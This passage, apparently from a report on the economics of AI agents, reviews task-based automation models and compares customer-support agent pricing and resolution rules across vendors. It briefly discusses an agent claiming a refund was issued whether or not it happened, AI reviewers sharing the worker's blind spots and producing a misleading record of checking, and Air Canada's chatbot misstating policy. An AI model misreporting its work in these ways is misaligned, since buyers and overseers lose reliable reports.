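The labour view and the software view differ on the price of a finished task. Many economists who study automation start instead with what the buyer can do once the task is finished, and on their view the human work around an agent determines how much the agent is worth. For example, an agent may close a company's books in an hour instead of a week. But if the auditors still need a fortnight and the board meets at the end of the month, the accounts come out on the same day as before.

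### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Much of this research builds on the model in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), which treats production as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Automation moves a task from people to machines. In the model, this always lowers workers' share of the income from production, and it may lower the demand for their work. Two things counteract these effects. Cheaper production can increase sales, and with them the need for the tasks people still do. New tasks also appear that people do better than machines.

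The accountant in the earlier bookkeeping example closes the books and plans the company's taxes. An agent takes over the first task but not the second, and someone now has the new task of reviewing the agent's entries. The agent's success rate at closing the books therefore doesn't determine whether the company still needs an accountant. The hours the agent saves may not lead to a job cut either. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews, points out that an organisation may use the saved time for more projects.

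### How the human part limits output

Suppose a firm's final output Y depends on the output of its agents, A, and on human effort, H. Economists often combine two such inputs like this:

Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily agent work and human work can replace each other. When σ is large, extra agent work can make up for missing human work, but when it is close to zero, the firm needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

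With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. If A and H both start at 1, Y is also 1. Tripling the agents' output lowers A^ρ to 1/27 and the bracket to about 0.519, which raises Y to 1.24, a gain of about 24%. If A keeps growing without limit, its term vanishes and Y approaches 1.26, so no increase in agent output can add more than about 26%. The human part has become a bottleneck, a step that limits final output however fast the others become. A buyer who pays by the task would pay for three times as many tasks to get about 24% more final output.

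Human effort also becomes more valuable. After the tripling, a further 10% increase in agent output raises Y by only 0.3%, while a 10% increase in human effort raises it by nearly 10%. A firm in this position should look for more people to do the human part, or at least for ways to free up the people it has.

All of this depends on σ. At σ = 0.5, tripling A raises output by 50%, and no increase in A can more than double it. At σ = 1 or above, output has no such limit. Economists have to estimate σ from data, as they have done with programming projects on GitHub, and its value may well be different for insurance claims.

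The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. Balsinde (2026) summarises a talk in which the economists Jones and Tonetti imagined infinite productivity in the tasks that software does today. They found that GDP would rise by only about 2%, because the remaining tasks would still limit production. Two per cent of Huang's $100 trillion world economy is $2 trillion, which is much closer to his figure for the tools market than to his figure for work.

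### When one bad task spoils the rest

In the formula above, agents are limited by how much human effort goes with them. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) focuses on quality instead. Its title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The paper assumes that a job's output equals the quality of all its tasks multiplied together, so if any task has zero quality, the whole output is worthless.

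Alex Imas's newsletter essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains the model step by step. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on the others.

Suppose a worker spends one day a week on each of five tasks and does each at a quality of 1. Output is the product of the five qualities, so it is also 1. An agent then takes over two of the tasks at a quality of only 0.8. The worker now has five days for three tasks and does each at a quality of 1.67, so output rises to 0.8² × 1.67³, or almost 3. The firm would gain from using the agent as long as the agent's quality was above 0.46.

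The size of that gain is hard to believe because it relies on quality rising in proportion to time, and an accountant who spends two thirds longer on a tax plan rarely produces one that is two thirds better. Still, some gain is plausible. The worker becomes more productive because the agent has taken over part of the job, and Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise when jobs are partly automated. They also argue that indexes of jobs' "exposure" to AI, which add up the automatable tasks one by one, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

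Unlike the earlier formula, this model sets no ceiling on output, so in that respect it is more favourable to agents. Because the model multiplies qualities, output would quadruple if the agent doubled its quality on both tasks. The human tasks limit output only when somebody does them badly. Whether a firm then needs fewer workers depends on how much more its customers buy. If output per worker triples and sales don't grow, the firm needs a third as many people.

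### Fewer handovers

So far the order of the tasks hasn't mattered, but it matters a great deal in the next model. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps that must all be completed. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person can check the result. AI can also do several consecutive steps, with a person checking only the last one. The paper calls this a chain.

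The distinction between assistants and agents fits this model closely. An assistant does one step and hands the work back, while the refund agent described earlier runs a chain of steps that an employee checks only at the end, if at all.

If any step in the chain fails, the whole attempt fails and the AI starts again. The expected human time is therefore the time needed for one check divided by the probability that every step succeeds. In their main example, the three steps have these values:

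| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected checking time if AI does this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm assigns each step separately, it should give the first two to a person and only the third to AI, for a total time of 35.4 units. But if AI runs all three, a person checks only the third, which takes 4 units. All three steps succeed together 25.65% of the time, so the expected time is 4 ÷ 0.2565, or 15.6 units. The firm should give AI the second step even though AI fails at it 70% of the time, because having a person do it would add a handover.

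This result depends on a quick and reliable final check. The person has to be able to tell from the last step alone that an earlier one went wrong, and a bad attempt must do no harm before the check. Those conditions are reasonable for a draft report but less reasonable for a refund, because the money has gone before anyone checks. Demirer and colleagues also treat the AI's work as free, although they say the same forces operate if it isn't. An agent that needs four attempts uses about four times the computing, and either the vendor or the buyer pays for it. Still, the chain in the example would beat assigning the steps one by one even if the final check took 9 units instead of 4.

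The order of steps can determine whether a firm uses AI at all. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the two kinds alternate, AI isn't worth using for any of them, and the work takes 28 units by hand. When the two steps AI does well are next to each other, AI can run them as a chain, and the total falls to about 24. So two jobs with the same tasks can gain different amounts from the same agent.

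Better AI may therefore also bring little for a while and then a lot. In another of their examples, the firm uses no AI until a measure of AI quality reaches 0.5. From there to about 0.92 it uses AI for one step, and above that it chains two. The return to further improvement jumps at each threshold, when the firm reorganises the work. Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Doing one task teaches a worker how to do related ones, so people keep doing some tasks that a machine could do. Automating the first few tasks in a related group therefore adds little, and automating the rest adds more.

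Demirer and colleagues compared their predictions with data on which steps people already give to AI. They took the order of steps from a library of business processes documented by practitioners and, for a wider range of occupations, had a language model generate it. The steps AI does are consecutive far more often than they would be by chance. Among similar steps in different workflows, AI is also more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it does. These patterns fit the predictions, but chaining may not have caused them, because neighbouring steps may share data or software that makes them all easier to automate.

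In the longer run, firms can also change which tasks make up each job. Broader jobs cost more because the worker needs more skills, while narrower ones require more handovers between people. Agents affect both costs, and Demirer and colleagues don't predict which effect will be larger.

### Working alone or only advising

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023, revised 2025) directly models the difference between agents and assistants. It compares an economy where AI can work by itself with one where it can only give advice. The AI is otherwise the same.

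People in their economy have different amounts of knowledge, from 0 to 1. Each person can work on one opportunity, such as drafting a contract, which comes with a problem of unknown difficulty. Someone with knowledge of 0.6 can solve 60% of problems. Anyone who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable colleague, who spends a fixed amount of time, h, on each question. Firms therefore split people into workers, who do routine work, and solvers, who handle the exceptions. If h is 0.5 and each worker can solve 42.5% of problems, a solver can support about three and a half workers.

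In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI turns computing power into any number of agents with the same knowledge. An autonomous agent can do whatever a person with that knowledge can do, as a worker or as a solver. A non-autonomous agent can only answer workers' questions. They assume that computing is plentiful compared with human time, but that there are still more opportunities than people and agents together can take on. Firms compete, make no profit and have at most two layers.

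Ide and Talamàs draw their graphs for h = 0.5, with knowledge spread evenly across the population, and for AI that can solve either 42.5% or 85% of problems. Solving the model with those values gives the following earnings, where 1 is the value of one completed opportunity:

| | No AI | AI that only advises | AI that can work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI solves 42.5% of problems** | | | |
| Least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
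| Most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 1.56 | 2.00 |
| **AI solves 85% of problems** | | | |
| Least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

The least knowledgeable people do best when AI can only advise. It doesn't compete with them for routine work, and its advice is free because there is more computing power than anyone can use. The most knowledgeable people do best when AI can work alone, because they can supervise a team of cheap agents. AI that only advises is less useful to them and may compete with them.

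The weaker autonomous AI leaves the least knowledgeable workers worse off than no AI at all, because agents take over routine work and the best solvers leave to supervise them. The least knowledgeable then get help from someone who can solve only 53% of problems, whereas their helper before AI could solve 76%. The stronger AI is good enough to help them itself, so they gain, but only about a seventh as much as they would from AI that could only advise.

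The weaker kind of autonomous AI also moves some workers from routine work into solving problems, while the stronger kind moves some solvers back into routine work. The same agent could therefore affect a poor country, where people need less knowledge to become solvers, differently from a rich one.

Total output is always higher when AI can work alone, because otherwise some computing power goes unused. Ide and Talamàs conclude that a government that restricts AI's autonomy trades output for equality.

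In their model, an autonomous agent rents for exactly what it could produce by itself, 0.425 or 0.85, which is also what a person with the same knowledge earns. An AI that only advises rents for nothing. The first price fits the labour view. The second is an extreme case of the software view, because spare capacity pushes the price down to the cost of supply, which the model sets at zero. But the autonomous agent commands that rent only while there is more work than people and agents can do. In an extension where computing exceeds the available opportunities, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. The agents' rent would presumably collapse too, since some would be idle.

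Ide and Talamàs acknowledge that real products fall between the two extremes. Harvey, their example, automates routine document review but can't argue in court. They also use the model to explain why studies of AI assistants often find that the weakest workers gain most, and warn that this finding may not carry over to agents. That warning is probably the most useful part of the paper for anyone forecasting the effects of agents from older evidence.

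The model generously assumes that an AI, like a human worker, recognizes when it can't solve a problem and asks for help. Real agents sometimes fail without detecting it, so someone has to check the work that looks finished as well as the work they hand back.

### The cost of checking

In the bookkeeping example, the agent accounts for only $12,000 of the company's $35,000 yearly cost once two vendors compete. If the agent's price fell by another 90%, the total would fall by less than a third, to $24,200, and most of that would be review.

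Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this to happen across the whole economy. They assume the cost of automating measurable work falls exponentially as computing and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the results falls much less, because people have limited time and may have to wait to find out whether a decision was right. The gap between what agents can do and what people can check therefore widens. In their model, the amount people can verify limits how much of the agents' output has real value.

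Firms may not stop at that limit. A firm that uses agents without checking their work gets the savings immediately, while some of the harm falls on others or appears later. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect the worst problems in work that is cheap to automate and too expensive to verify. They also expect a shortage of reviewers. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that automates junior work trains fewer people who can check the agents later.

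Their central assumption is easier to accept for some kinds of work than for others. A program can confirm in seconds that an invoice matches an order, but confirming that a company entered the right market takes much longer, however quickly an agent wrote the plan.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, asks how the human effort grows with the size of the task. Liang divides a task into E small decisions and assumes that:

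- the decisions are roughly independent of one another;
- a fixed share of them is new to the agent, so a person has to say what is wanted;
- checking takes time in proportion to the amount of output;
- the person knows what they want from the start;
- the agent learns nothing during the task.

Human effort is then a constant multiplied by E. Twice the task needs twice the human time, however good the agent is.

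A better agent does reduce the human effort needed per decision. Liang simulated tasks in which 30% of the decisions were new. People spent 0.84 units of effort per decision with an ordinary agent, and 0.36 units, or 57% less, with one that made fewer mistakes, caught most of those it made and needed less checking. But when the task doubled in size, the human effort still doubled with either agent.

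Liang admits that the proportional result is "essentially bookkeeping", because it more or less follows from the assumptions. The model's contribution is a list of conditions under which the result would not hold. If software can test the agent's work automatically, checking no longer has to grow with the output, although a person must still specify the new decisions. If the agent learns what the person wants as it works, the effort of explaining could grow much more slowly than the task. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail.

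Checking is hard to give up on long tasks because small errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Having an agent do several steps in a row reduces handovers, as Demirer and colleagues show, but each extra step makes it more likely that the person at the end will have to send the work back.

### Stopping short of full automation

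If the last few per cent of accuracy are expensive, a firm may prefer to leave them to people. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, treat automation as a matter of degree. They assume that each further gain in accuracy costs more than the one before, a pattern they estimate from experiments in training AI models. They also assume that a more accurate model saves people more time because it leaves less uncertainty for them to resolve.

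In an invented example that follows the pattern of the model, a firm pays $100,000 a year in wages for a task. An AI system that can handle 80% of the work costs $2,000 a year to develop and maintain, and that cost rises tenfold each time the share left to people halves. At 80%, the firm pays $2,000 for the system and $20,000 for people, or $22,000 in all. At 90%, it pays $20,000 for the system and $10,000 for people, or $30,000 in all, so stopping at 80% is cheaper.

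Suppose a vendor spreads the development cost over a hundred such firms. Each firm then pays a total of $10,200 at 90%, $7,000 at 95% and $22,500 at 97.5%. The best choice moves from 80% to 95%, which is still short of 100%.

Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 visual tasks, using a survey of 3,778 workers and experts to determine how accurate each task needs to be. When every firm develops its own system, automation is worthwhile for about 11% of the pay attached to these tasks, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. When firms share a service or an agent, that share rises sharply, and the firms that adopt usually automate most of the task.

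That second finding favors vendors. They sell the same agent to many customers, so they can afford accuracy that no single customer would pay for. But the estimates cover only computer vision, and applying them to agents that write, program or negotiate is an extrapolation. Li and colleagues think the same cost pattern holds for those agents.

The cases left to people may also cost more than the average case, which the arithmetic leaves out. *The Last Human Gate* explains that a success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether they do. If an agent handles 80% of insurance claims, but those claims used to take up only half of the staff's hours, the vendor can truthfully advertise the 80% even though the firm saves at most half of its labour cost.

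*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) concludes instead that a single task goes entirely to a person or an agent, whichever has the lower full cost. That cost includes training, operation and the risk of mistakes, legal trouble or a damaged reputation. People and agents share a task only if their costs are equal or if something requires a person to take part. A firm can still use both, because costs differ between tasks.

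The disagreement comes from different assumptions about cost. Banerjee and colleagues assume that doing 100% of a task with an agent costs twice as much as doing 50% of it, while Li and colleagues assume that the second half can cost far more than the first. Li's assumption seems closer to real work, where some cases are much harder than others. But if a firm can split a task into easy and hard cases and treat them as two tasks, the two models lead to much the same recommendations.

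### If agents learn the rest

Those who see agents as labour can reply that all these models assume some work stays with humans. Something has to specify the task, connect it to the next one and review it, but it does not have to be a person. If agents learn to do these things too, the human bottleneck disappears.

In the formula with A and H, the ceiling on output is 1.26 when σ is 0.25 and the two inputs are weighted equally. If agents take over much of the human part, so that its weight falls from a half to a tenth while human effort stays at 1, the ceiling rises to 2.15. With a weight of a hundredth, it is 4.6. These are large gains, but the ceiling disappears only when agents can do everything. Extra agents can then supply both inputs, so tripling the number of agents triples output.

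The last human task could therefore be the most valuable one to automate, which gives firms a strong reason to work on it. Imas's essay compares spending $10 million to automate one of twenty tasks with spending the same amount to automate the only task left. The second investment lets the firm stop paying the worker altogether. A reader commenting on the essay concludes that workers in such jobs would become more and more valuable as agents took over their other tasks, and then lose the job almost overnight. Rising wages during partial automation would therefore not be evidence that the job was safe.

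Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, give a reason to expect the last stage of automation to be slower. In their model, automated tasks generate data that help machines take on more tasks. Depending on the conditions, the economy ends up either partly or fully automated. Even on the way to full automation, the share of tasks done by people eventually shrinks slowly, following a power law. For instance, if that share were proportional to one over the number of years, it would take ten years to fall from 10% to 5% and another eighty to reach 1%. The few tasks people still do can matter for a long time if the rest of production depends on them.

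Review is awkward to hand over to AI because, as Catalini and colleagues warn, an AI checking another AI may share its blind spots. If a worker agent makes a mistake in one case out of ten and a reviewer catches 90% of mistakes, one case in a hundred goes out wrong. But if the reviewer runs on the same model and misses every mistake the worker makes, the rate stays at one in ten, and the company has a misleading record of having checked. Ide and Talamàs build an extreme version of this into their model, where no firm uses AI both to do the work and to help with it, because the second agent has no information that the first lacks.

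Different models, automatic tests and access to outside records could make AI review more independent, so its lack of independence is a weaker barrier than a shortage of human time. Responsibility is a harder barrier to remove, because neither an AI reviewer nor the agent can pay for a mistake. Catalini and colleagues expect the profit in selling finished work to go to companies that can insure the result. To replace the human reviewer, a vendor would have to take on the risk of mistakes, which it could price only after agreeing with the buyer on what counts as a failure.

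## How finished work is defined and charged for

The first two views are easiest to check against real contracts in customer support, because several vendors publish both their prices and the rules for when they may charge them. Some charge for every attempt (usage-based pricing), and others charge only for an agreed result (outcome-based pricing). Most combine one of these with a subscription (hybrid pricing).

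### What the vendors charge

Intercom, which has renamed itself Fin after its AI agent, charges for the agent by the result and for its assistant by the user. Salesforce completed its purchase of the company on 10 September (Salesforce, 2026). Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent with any helpdesk* still lists the agent at 99 cents per "outcome", usually a resolved question, with a minimum of 50 outcomes a month. The assistant, Copilot, helps support workers find answers and costs $35 per user per month.

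Fin's agent can also sort sales leads. Each lead costs the buyer $9.99 if the agent classifies it as worth pursuing and $0.99 if not. The computing is presumably much the same in both cases, so the tenfold difference must reflect what a good lead is worth to the buyer. That fits the labour view better than the software view. However, the 99-cent list price is the same whether a reply from the buyer's own staff costs $20 or $2.

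In April 2026 HubSpot, which sells software for marketing and customer records, stopped charging $1.00 for every conversation its agent handled and began charging $0.50 for each one it resolved. HubSpot reports that the agent resolves 65% of conversations, so its average revenue per conversation fell from $1.00 to about 33 cents. A cut of about two thirds is roughly what one would expect if competition were pushing prices down towards the cost of providing the service.

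Salesforce has tried several units of charge for Agentforce, its range of agents. It first charged $2 per conversation. In May 2025 it added credits, which work out at $0.10 for each action an agent takes (Salesforce, 2025). Salesforce explained the change by comparing a lawyer paid $300 an hour with a neighbour's teenager paid $30 to mow the lawn. But a standard action costs the same whether the agent looks up an answer or updates a customer's record, so the charge reflects the amount of work more than its value. In July 2026 the company added a ready-made Help Agent at $2 per resolution. Salesforce still offers per-user pricing for agents that employees use, and its *Agentforce Pricing* lists licences at $125 per user per month with unmetered use, or $5 with use charged in credits.

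The choice of billing unit can matter more than the choice of vendor. In one of Salesforce's examples, an agent checks a customer's email address and looks up an order. This takes two actions and costs 20 cents in credits, but $2 if billed per conversation. At 600 such exchanges a month, the bill is $120 with credits or $1,200 with per-conversation pricing. The commentary *Salesforce's new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right* reports that people who work with Salesforce products were already calling the company's mixture of prices "a hedge rather than a settled answer".

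Atlassian has kept its per-seat pricing and added charges for usage. *Manage usage for AI agent resolutions* lists a price of $1.00 per resolution, falling to $0.85 for customers who buy at least 200,000 a year in advance. The agent is free until charges start on 3 December 2026. Extra usage is switched on by default for most customers, and the initial limit for support is 25,000 resolutions a month. A rush of questions could therefore raise a monthly bill by as much as $25,000 before the agent stopped resolving them.

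Zendesk, another support-software company, no longer publishes a price. In early 2025 it listed $1.50 per resolution bought in advance and $2 for pay-as-you-go. Algomo's *Zendesk pricing* (2026), a competitor's review, found no figure on Zendesk's price page on 4 September 2026. Zendesk refers customers to its sales staff. In late 2024 it began letting customers move spending between human seats and automated resolutions, as The Letter Two's *Zendesk Unveils AI Dynamic Pricing Plan to Make Service Automation More Flexible* (2024) reports. When customers need fewer seats, Zendesk can therefore keep the money they would have saved.

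Google Cloud charges for each session, whether or not the agent helps. Its *Customer Experience Agent Studio Pricing* lists $0.50 per chat or voice session.

| Vendor | List price | If the customer stops replying |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 per outcome | Billed after 24 hours, if the agent's last message was an answer |
| HubSpot | $0.50 per resolved conversation | Billed after 72 hours, if the agent gave a sourced answer or performed an action |
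| Salesforce Help Agent | $2 per resolution | Billed after two hours by message or ten minutes by voice |
| Salesforce Agentforce | $2 per conversation or $0.10 per action | Billed either way |
| Zendesk | Negotiated | An AI model reads the conversation after 72 hours; billed if it passes |
| Atlassian | $1.00 per resolution, less in bulk | An AI model judges the conversation; billed if it passes |
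| Google Cloud | $0.50 per session | Billed either way |

### When a question counts as resolved

Usually only the customer knows whether an answer worked, and most customers have no reason to report back. Intercom charges for its agent Fin when a customer confirms that an answer worked, and it counts a reply such as "Ok thanks" as confirmation. It also charges for what it calls an assumed resolution, in which the customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for anything else. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, a business partner's account, wrongly describes a stricter rule, under which Intercom charges only when a customer confirms that the answer resolved the issue.

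Vendors have a clear reason to bill for conversations that end in silence as well as those in which the customer confirms that the problem is solved. Suppose 6,000 customers talk to an agent and never ask for a person. Of these, 500 thank it, 5,000 leave satisfied without saying so, and 500 give up. At Fin's price of 99 cents, a vendor that billed only for the thanks would collect $495 for solving 5,500 problems. It would have to charge $10.89 per confirmation to earn 99 cents for each problem solved. If it also billed for silence, it would collect $5,940, including $495 for customers who gave up. The buyer would then pay $1.08 for each problem solved, which is not a bad deal as long as few customers give up.

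Vendors differ in how they limit charges for unresolved problems. Fin removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in another billing period. It doesn't charge if its last message was a question that the customer never answered. It charges for a customer who leaves annoyed without asking for help, unless the agent detects the annoyance and passes the case on.

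Salesforce advertises that its Help Agent doesn't charge for a conversation if the customer asks for a person or "walks away unhappy", but the detailed rules define these exemptions more narrowly. In *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Prasad Raje, who runs the product, told Martin that a billable session needs at least two turns of messages and no explicitly negative final feedback. It must also end without a request for a person, unless the final feedback is explicitly positive. A customer who closes the browser tab and goes to a competitor therefore counts as a success once the session times out. Raje's defence was that Salesforce can't see why someone closed a tab, which is true, but the buyer still pays $2 for the session.

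Small changes in wording can also change what customers pay. In June 2026, HubSpot's rules ruled out a charge if there was any handoff to a human within 72 hours of the last message. By August, HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent* counted only handoffs the customer triggered, so a support worker who notices a poor answer and steps in unprompted no longer prevents the charge. Under the August wording, a support desk whose staff step in this way on 500 conversations a month would pay HubSpot an extra $250 a month, on top of staff wages. The later text may only spell out what HubSpot was already doing.

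In May 2024, a Zendesk customer complained on the company's forum that Zendesk had counted conversations as resolved because the user had left, even though they were "clearly not resolved." Another customer called this a major flaw in the Zendesk thread *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*. Some older rules were even looser. According to Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, the company counted a resolution for one of its chat tools when the agent suggested a help article and the user clicked on the preview, provided the user didn't then ask for help or complain.

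Since 18 May 2026, Zendesk has sorted successful conversations into two groups. After 72 hours without a follow-up, a language model checks whether the agent satisfied the request. Conversations that pass are "verified" and count against the business's allowance. The others are "contained", meaning the user left but the check did not confirm that the request was satisfied, and they are free. Atlassian also uses an AI judge, and its *About customer service agent resolutions* excludes conversations in which the agent says it can't help.

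A judge like this keeps some silent failures off the bill, which makes it fairer to buyers than a timer. But it evaluates only the transcript, so an agent that writes "I've issued your refund" may pass whether or not the money arrives. The vendor also runs the judge and earns more when it is lenient. Zendesk lets administrators see why the system classified each conversation as it did, so a buyer can at least check a sample.

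Billing and reporting can also use different definitions. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the automation rate on its dashboard now includes contained conversations, which Zendesk doesn't bill for. If an agent handles 10,000 conversations, of which 4,500 are verified and 1,500 contained, the reported rate rises from 45% to 60% even though the agent resolves no more conversations. Comparing the rates that vendors advertise is therefore unwise. Salesforce gives 76% as Fin's average and 70% for the agent on its own help site, and HubSpot gives 65%, but these rates reflect different definitions of a resolution and different mixes of customers.

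### One support desk under seven tariffs

Suppose a company's customers ask 10,000 questions a month, and each costs $5 if a person answers it. Without an agent, the company spends $50,000 a month on answering them. If an agent resolves 6,000 of the questions at Fin's price of $0.99 each, the company pays the vendor $5,940 and spends $20,000 on people to answer the other 4,000, for a total of $25,940.

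The next table repeats the calculation for other pricing plans. It assumes every agent is equally good and every vendor would bill for the same 6,000 questions, and it leaves out subscription and setup fees. The last column shows the total if the agent is half as good.

| Charge | Paid to the vendor if 6,000 settled | Total cost if 6,000 settled | Total cost if 3,000 settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce credits, two actions per question | $2,000 | $22,000 | $37,000 |
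| HubSpot, $0.50 per resolution | $3,000 | $23,000 | $36,500 |
| Google, $0.50 per session | $5,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 |
| Fin, $0.99 per outcome | $5,940 | $25,940 | $37,970 |
| Atlassian, $1.00 per resolution | $6,000 | $26,000 | $38,000 |
| Salesforce Help Agent, $2 per resolution | $12,000 | $32,000 | $41,000 |
| Salesforce, $2 per conversation | $20,000 | $40,000 | $55,000 |

At $2 per conversation, an agent that handles 10,000 conversations costs $20,000 regardless of how many it resolves. If the company expects to save $5 per resolution, the agent must resolve more than 4,000 conversations, or 40%, to save more than it costs. At 3,000, the company would lose $5,000. Charging 99 cents per resolution removes that risk, because the company pays only when it expects a larger saving.

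Outcome-based pricing is not always cheaper. Google's $0.50 per session costs less per resolved question than the Help Agent's $2 per resolution if Google's agent resolves more than a quarter of the questions. A buyer confident that an agent will work is often better off paying for attempts. The price per result is higher partly because the vendor carries the risk of failure, and a buyer who has already run a trial may not need to pay for that.

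If 600 of the 6,000 settled questions come back and people have to answer them, their work adds $3,000. At Fin's price, the total rises to $28,940 if the customers phone, because the company pays for both the resolution and the call. If all 600 return to their original conversations instead, Fin cancels $594 of its charges and the total is $28,346. At $2 per conversation, the total rises from $40,000 to $43,000.

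On these numbers, and at Fin's price, customers would have to come back with about 80% of the "resolved" questions before the agent cost more than it saved. Losing customers altogether is the larger danger. If each lost customer costs the company $200 in profit, losing 120 a month wipes out the saving of about $24,000. That is 2% of the 6,000 people whose questions the agent supposedly settled, and no vendor's definition of a resolution takes these losses into account.

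Fin's price is about a fifth of the $5 this company pays for a human reply, HubSpot's is a tenth and the Help Agent's is two fifths. All three are well below the ceiling that wages set, so the buyer keeps most of the saving. But these shares depend on what a human reply costs, and a company that pays $2 for one would save nothing by using the Help Agent.

Oddly, one company now sells a resolution at both $0.99 and $2. The two prices apply to different agents and use different definitions of a resolution. Mansfield, a consultant who advises software buyers, treats the $2 price and the minimum purchase of 1,000 resolutions as opening positions for large customers to negotiate. If the $2 price lasts alongside Fin's $0.99, buyers must see some difference between the two worth paying for.

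### What a paid result encourages

Economists have studied contracts like these for decades as a principal–agent problem, in which one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, to do work the principal can't fully observe. The "agent" here would be the software vendor, not its software. Paying for results should make the vendor try harder, but only on what the contract counts as a result.

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why paying for a measured result can backfire. If a worker has two duties and the employer can measure only one, a strong reward for that one draws effort away from the other. The employer may then do better with a weaker reward or a fixed wage. A support agent has at least two such duties, ending the conversation and giving a correct answer, and the first is easy to count.

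Suppose a vendor's engineers can spend the next month either making the option to speak to a person harder to find, which would raise the share of questions billed as resolved by three percentage points, or fixing a rare error in how the agent explains the returns policy. On a support desk with 10,000 questions a month, the first change would earn the vendor an extra $297 a month at Fin's price, while the second would earn nothing until a customer noticed the error and threatened to leave. Competition for renewals gives vendors a reason to fix such errors, but that incentive is slower and weaker than the extra monthly revenue.

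The same flat price also encourages a vendor to concentrate on easy questions. Suppose a difficult question costs the vendor 80 cents in computing to attempt, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time. At 99 cents per success, the vendor would earn an average of 59 cents per attempt, which doesn't cover its costs. It should therefore pass the question straight to a person, even though the buyer would have gained an average of $2.41 from the attempt. Any price per success between $1.33 and $5 would leave both of them better off. Vendors that charge different prices for different results, as Fin does for sales leads, can avoid some of this waste, but they have more results to define.

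As with insurance claims, the cases left to people may cost more than the average case. If the 4,000 questions that people answer on the support desk cost $7 each instead of $5, the total at Fin's price is $33,940, and the buyer saves about $16,000, a third less than the expected $24,000.

Under pricing by attempt, a vendor paid by the action has less reason to complete a task in as few steps as possible, and one paid by the conversation can earn twice when a customer has to ask again. The advantage of these units is that both sides can agree on whether an action or conversation took place without judging whether it was satisfactory.

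Disputes over results are harder to settle because both the buyer and the vendor affect the results. The agent answers from the buyer's help articles, so if those are poor, it resolves fewer cases and the vendor earns less through no fault of its own. The buyer could also exploit the rules by having the agent identify each customer, collect the details and then hand every case to a person. Zendesk counts that as an assisted escalation and doesn't deduct it from the buyer's allowance. Salesforce also doesn't charge for a Help Agent session that ends in an escalation, even when the agent has first done what the company calls "many valuable activities".

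Fin charges for some handoffs to a person. If the buyer has set up a procedure that is meant to end with a handoff, such as collecting documents for an insurance claim, Fin counts the completed handoff as an outcome and bills 99 cents. It doesn't charge if the customer simply asks for a person or the procedure breaks down. Charging for planned handoffs is reasonable, since the agent has done what the buyer asked. But a bill for "outcomes" can then include cases that the buyer's employees still have to finish, and a buyer who budgets for $5 saved per outcome will save less than expected.

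A company also can't easily know what would have happened without the agent. Some of the 6,000 customers might have found the answer on the website. The company would never have paid $5 for those questions, so the agent saved it nothing by answering them, but each one still costs 99 cents. A company could estimate the agent's effect by hiding it from a random tenth of visitors and comparing the share of each group that contacted a person. None of the published definitions requires this test, and vendors would probably be reluctant to offer it.

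Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* predicts haggling over definitions. When Martin asked how a customer could challenge a charge, Raje said the fixed rules were meant to minimise disputes and that Salesforce could supply transcripts to show it had applied them correctly. Transcripts would settle whether a session met the definition, but they wouldn't help a buyer who thinks the definition itself is wrong, so buyers are better off negotiating it before they sign.

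### Who pays for a wrong answer

Under outcome-based pricing, the buyer pays no fee when the agent visibly fails, but a mistake can cost the buyer hundreds of times the fee and may look like a success. If an agent wrongly gives a customer a $200 refund, the conversation ends with a happy customer and the vendor collects its 99-cent fee.

The best-known legal case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. This was wrong, and another page on the airline's website gave the correct policy. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that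 argument, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The chatbot's answer would probably have counted as a resolution under most of the rules described above. Moffatt got a clear reply, believed it and bought the tickets. The mistake became clear only when the airline refused to pay, and by then a 24-hour or 72-hour window would have closed.

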